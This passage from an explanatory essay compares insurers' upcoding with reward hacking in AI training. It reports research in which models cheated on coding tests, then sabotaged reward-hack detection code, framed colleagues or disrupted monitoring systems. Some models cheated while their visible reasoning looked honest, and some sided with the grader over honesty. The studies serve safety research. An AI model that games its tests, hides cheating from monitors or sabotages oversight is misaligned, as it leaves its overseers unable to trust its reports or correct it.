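In the audits with fines, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.6 to 6.5. Becker's model predicts the same result for the 2, 5 and 20 percent audits because their expected fines are equal. Nearly all the improvement came between 2 and 5 percent. Going from 5 to 20 percent added half a percentage point, which is less than the variation between runs.

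Rare, severe audits halved the share of the policy's score gain that didn't reflect better answers. They hardly changed its win rate, so the answers themselves were not noticeably better.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt, and changes the policy in proportion to the gap. The most negative gap was −1.3 without audits, −7.5 with frequent audits and −28.7 with rare ones. A few heavily fined answers therefore dominated the updates, and training pushed the policy away from everything in those answers, including anything good.

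This noise grows quickly as audits become rarer. Suppose a certain kind of answer has an expected fine of 1, and the audit rate is p. The fine is then 1/p with probability p and zero otherwise, so its variance is 1/p − 1. That is 4 at an audit rate of 20 percent and 49 at 2 percent. To average out the noise equally well at the lower rate, the developer would need about 12 times as many answers. Auditing 2 percent of those takes more audits than auditing 20 percent of the original number, so the saving that makes rare, severe punishment attractive in Becker's model disappears.

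The conditions differ in more than noise, because more frequent audits also put more of the gold reward into training, which could improve the policy without deterring gaming. To check this, the researchers ran audits at a 5 percent rate that replaced the score but imposed no fine. The win rate rose by only 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 points with the fine, so they credit deterrence with most of the effect. They didn't run the same check at 20 percent. If the benefit of the extra gold reward grew in proportion to the audit rate, it would be 5.6 points at 20 percent, more than the whole gain of 4.8. It probably grows more slowly, since training on the gold reward alone raised the win rate by only 9.1 points, but it could still explain much of the result at 20 percent.

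The condition without a fine is also the closest to CMS's audits, which only take back the overpayment. That condition did little to improve the policy, as we would expect from the arithmetic for insurers.

Targeted audits checked an answer when the Qwen proxy scored it much higher than a Llama-family proxy did. They had the highest win rate of the partial audits, but the two proxies disagreed more as training went on, so the researchers audited 8.2 percent of answers instead of the planned 5 percent. Per audit, random checks worked about as well. There were also weak signs that the policy learned to stay just below the disagreement level that triggered an audit.

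Replacing audits with a penalty on length, a visible symptom of the gaming, made answers shorter but lowered the win rate to 60.4 percent, below the result with no audits.

### Whether insurers and models respond for the same reason

An insurer can respond to a fine that it has never paid, so this experiment does not show that CMS should audit insurers often and fine them lightly. An insurer's lawyers can read about Kaiser's settlement and tell doctors to stop adding diagnoses to old notes. The policy trained in the experiment could learn from a fine only after writing an answer that incurred one. Each training step used 512 answers, so an audit rate of 2 percent meant about ten audits per step. At the start of training, only about one of those ten answers would have exceeded the tolerance.

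An insurer's finance department therefore has no close equivalent to the noise that weakened rare fines in training. CMS has other reasons to prefer frequent, mild audits. An insurer discounts a penalty that may arrive 14 years later, and a very large penalty gives the insurer a reason to sue, in a case the government may lose. The recommendation is the same for insurers and models, but the experiment supports it only for models that learn by trial and error. Similarly, heavier penalties in Liu and colleagues' simulated rules delayed the first exploit more than they reduced the number of loopholes the model found.

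The audits also measured different things. Wang and colleagues' auditors scored the answer itself by the experiment's standard of quality. CMS's auditors check only whether a medical record supports a code, so they pass true diagnoses that change nothing for the patient. A developer who audits a coding agent by confirming that its tests really passed can likewise miss code that works only on those tests. Medicare has never fined insurers for diagnoses that nobody acted on, so its history can't show how well an audit of the care itself would work.

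## Whether training makes a model seek the score itself

Fines and payment rules change which diagnoses are profitable to find, but they don't change an insurer's desire for profit. Training may change what a model pursues, because it alters the model itself. If training on a flawed score does this, the change may also affect the model's work on tasks that nobody scores, and correcting the score later may not undo it.

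"Seeking the score" can mean three things. The simplest is repeating behaviour that scored well. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game for points. The agent had no concept of a score, but it drove in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

A model can also work out what its grader (the process that scores it) rewards and do that, whatever it is. Researchers call this reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that a reward-seeking model needn't cheat. It may see that it could write code that merely passes the tests, reason that a grader would probably catch this, and solve the problem properly instead. The developer sees good behaviour, but it may last only as long as the model expects to be checked.

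Finally, a model that learns to cheat may start to behave badly in ways that training never rewarded, such as sabotaging its users' work. This is called emergent misalignment. A model could show any one of the three without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### How cheating on tests affected other conduct

The best-known case of emergent misalignment from reward hacking comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a model on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training runs, choosing tasks whose tests had loopholes. For instance, a program could exit with a success code before the tests ran. The researchers first made sure the model knew about such tricks, either by describing them in its instructions or by training it on invented articles about them.

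After the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time, although nothing in the training had rewarded sabotage.

Changing one line of the training instructions to present cheating as acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent, even though the model still cheated almost whenever it could. In the framework that Puria (2026) sets out in *Puria's Shortform*, rewarding a behaviour also strengthens the motivation behind it, which could explain the result. Rewarding a model for cheating against its developer's wishes may strengthen a general disregard for those wishes, whereas a model that cheats with permission is only following instructions.

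Outsiders can't examine Anthropic's model or its training tasks, so AISI researchers Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment on open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used difficult programming problems with three loopholes. The table covers every run in which a model learned about the loopholes only from invented articles and then cheated.

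| Model and run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitoring system | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 5.5% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 1.5% |

The models cheated consistently, but most of the increase in their other misconduct came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague. The rate on that test differed by 26 percentage points between two runs of the same small model.

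Two other results weaken the link between cheating and wider misbehaviour. In two of the four models, training on the invented articles increased misbehaviour before the models had learned to cheat, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their models. Some of the harm may therefore come from training on text about cheating. Permission to cheat also didn't clearly reduce misbehaviour. In the one model on which Golechha and colleagues tried it, the rates of framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor were highest when the instructions allowed or encouraged cheating.

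The open models may have been too small to show the effect reliably. Even training one of them directly on insecure code, which had caused wider misbehaviour in earlier work, raised its overall rate of misbehaviour by only about 4 percentage points. Golechha and colleagues also suspect that three loopholes are few enough to memorise. One reader of their work supported this by deleting a trained model's written reasoning and letting it continue from there. The model still cheated in all 20 samples, so its cheating looks more like a habit than a means to an end.

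In a few runs, a stronger drift penalty unexpectedly led the model to work through the problem honestly in its written reasoning and then cheat in its final answer. Those models misbehaved less elsewhere, but a developer who relied on reading their reasoning would have missed the cheating.

### Teaching a model what its grader rewards

A reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developer intends behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart by changing what models had learned about their graders and checking whether the models' behaviour changed to match.

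The researchers trained each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and academic papers, which described what different parties preferred. They didn't put the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. In one set of documents, the grader gave higher scores to Python code that builds a list in a single expression, while users preferred an explicit loop. Neither style is better. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the model had no example to copy.

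The documents had to name a rival party because, in early trials that gave only one party's preference, models guessed that others shared it. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured a certain style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too.

The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite sets of documents and compared them:

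grader gap = rate of a style when the grader rewards it and users prefer the opposite − rate of the same style when the two preferences are swapped

Suppose the first copy uses single expressions in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent. The gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model with a fixed habit would have a gap of about zero, and a model that followed users' preferences instead of the grader's would have a negative gap.

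As a check, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the party each model was trained to please every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, since the model they started from already favoured the grader.

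They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run that targeted capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against users, the leadership or European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap changed much less. If later checkpoints were only better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too.

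Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
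| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after reading that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty as it had before reading any documents, but it almost never did so after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. A habit of breaking promises can't explain this difference, because a habit would produce similar rates in both conditions. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators, the gap between the conditions was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

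This is hard to reconcile with the strong version of Turner's argument, though Turner left open whether it holds for language models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Thoughts about the grader were evidently helping the model score well, so training could strengthen them.

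### Whether the result is more than an artefact

The experiments are artificial in important ways. The documents were false, the promise-breaking task forced a choice that users would seldom pose, and the o3 checkpoints lacked the safety training that a released model gets. The increase was clear on short programming tasks and the promise task but smaller and mixed on two other sets, and the researchers don't know why. In tests designed to provoke explicit reasoning about a grader, the early and late checkpoints reasoned this way at nearly the same rate, 30 to 32 percent. The evidence that reward-seeking grew therefore comes from the experiments with documents, not from an increase in explicit reasoning about graders.

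vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The effect did not appear. Yet *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* reports that about three more weeks of this kind of training roughly doubled how often a larger Olmo model stated that it was being tested. If both results hold, a model can become more alert to tests without becoming more willing to side with the grader.

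A model that cheats may also have no general aim. It may have learned to mark difficult tests as ones to skip, without reasoning about who scores it. Højmark and colleagues checked for this with two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. In the model based on OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on the list-writing style rose from 33 to 86 points. Copying the list style the grader prefers is unrelated to cheating on tests, so this model had learned something broader than a trick. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Redwood had also judged this model's cheating to be less deeply learned.

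So training can make a model seek reward, but it doesn't always. The o3 result is better evidence about leading models than the Olmo result, because it comes from a real developer's training run. But we can't tell from a single run how common the change is.

### Why more varied training might favour reward-seeking

Several groups are trying to explain when training produces a trait that nobody intended. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. In its simplest form for training, it is:

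change in how common a trait is = step size × covariance of the trait with reward

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model mentions its grader in 20 percent of its answers. Those answers pass 70 percent of the time and the others 50 percent, so the average pass rate is 54 percent. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and suppose training multiplies each answer's probability by 1 plus the step size times the answer's score minus the average. With a step size of 0.5, the share of answers that mention the grader grows by a factor of 1 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 1.08, from 20 to 21.6 percent. This increase of 1.6 percentage points equals the step size times the covariance between mentioning the grader and passing, 0.5 × 0.032.

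The equation doesn't require the trait to cause the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking* ran a small simulation that rewarded only the quality of an action. Some actions also had a second feature, which became more common when it was correlated with quality and rarer when the correlation was reversed. Training couldn't create the feature if no action had it to begin with.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, develops a related framework for dividing a change in a trait among the training pressures behind it. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

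In a hypothetical example, a developer divides 1,000 practice sessions equally among a model's training environments. The model needs 50 sessions to master a trick that works in only one environment, and 500 to learn to work out what a grader checks, which it can practise in any environment. With five environments, the model gets 200 sessions in each, enough to master every trick. With 100 environments, it gets only ten in each, too few to master any of the tricks, but all 1,000 sessions can still count towards learning to work out what a grader checks.

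*Physics of RL* turns this intuition into equations and simulates them. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win, and the boundary between winning and losing is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. This result assumes that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average, and that this skill carries over to new environments at least as well as other skills do. It also assumes that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help a reward-seeking model with that task, an assumption the paper's author considers unrealistic.

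Readers raised a more basic objection, that arithmetic also carries over to new environments but isn't reward-seeking. Doing what the user asks also works across environments, and developers hope models will learn to do that. Training on varied environments therefore doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking over doing what the user asks. Reward-seeking scores higher only where graders reward something other than what users want, so more accurate graders should weaken the pressure towards it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that training could equally favour related aims other than high reward on the current task, and that these would carry different risks.

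Van der Weij and colleagues tested their framework on several training set-ups, which supports using it to explain changes in a trait. The prediction about variety needs a separate experiment, because Højmark and colleagues compared earlier with later training, not narrow with varied training. The o3 result therefore fits the prediction without testing it. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on 5, 50 and 500 environments with the same computing budget, and measure the grader gap in each copy.

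### Whether insurers changed in a similar way

Insurers are reward-seeking in Højmark and colleagues' sense if their behaviour follows what Medicare pays for, as it did when UnitedHealth dropped the toe test. Medicare's latest formula allows a larger test, because CMS stopped paying insurers extra for malnutrition and angina even though patients with those conditions needed the same care as before.

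Suppose that after the payment for malnutrition diagnoses ended, recorded malnutrition fell from 40 to 15 per 1,000 enrollees in Medicare Advantage, and from 20 to 18 in traditional Medicare. These numbers are invented. The extra fall of 23 per 1,000 would measure how many diagnoses insurers had recorded to get the payment. If recording stayed high instead, insurers were either recording the diagnoses for some other purpose or continuing out of habit.

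The existing evidence suggests that insurers' coding doesn't spread far beyond the diagnoses that pay. UnitedHealth's doctors recorded senile purpura far less often in their traditional Medicare patients, so they hadn't picked up a general habit of recording it. Zapzalka and colleagues' comparison of paid and unpaid conditions supports the same conclusion. Neither finding resembles the spread of misbehaviour that MacDiarmid and colleagues saw in their model.

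The way insurers reorganised may be a closer parallel. UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana have bought or built businesses that visit or treat patients, and each business has managers and staff whose jobs depend partly on finding diagnoses. The parent companies sought profit all along, but people inside them may have acquired new aims, which could persist after the payments shrink. The purchases alone don't show this, because owning medical practices also lets an insurer control the cost of treatment.

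Doctors who change employers could provide better evidence. Meyers and colleagues followed doctors who joined corporate practices, and researchers could also follow those who leave for jobs where nobody pays for diagnoses. If their patients' risk scores drop immediately, the doctors were responding to the incentive or to the employer's software, but if the scores stay high for years, the doctors kept the habit, as a trained model would. Doctors who dislike intensive coding may be the most likely to leave, so the comparison should use those who left because a practice closed or was sold.

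Testing for a wider decline in conduct would require outcomes that coding revenue doesn't directly affect, such as how often an insurer wrongly refuses treatment. Researchers could compare these outcomes before and after an insurer reorganised around coding, using similar insurers that didn't reorganise as a control. Even if they found a clear decline, the same executives might have pushed for both more diagnoses and more refusals, an explanation that wouldn't apply to a model in training.
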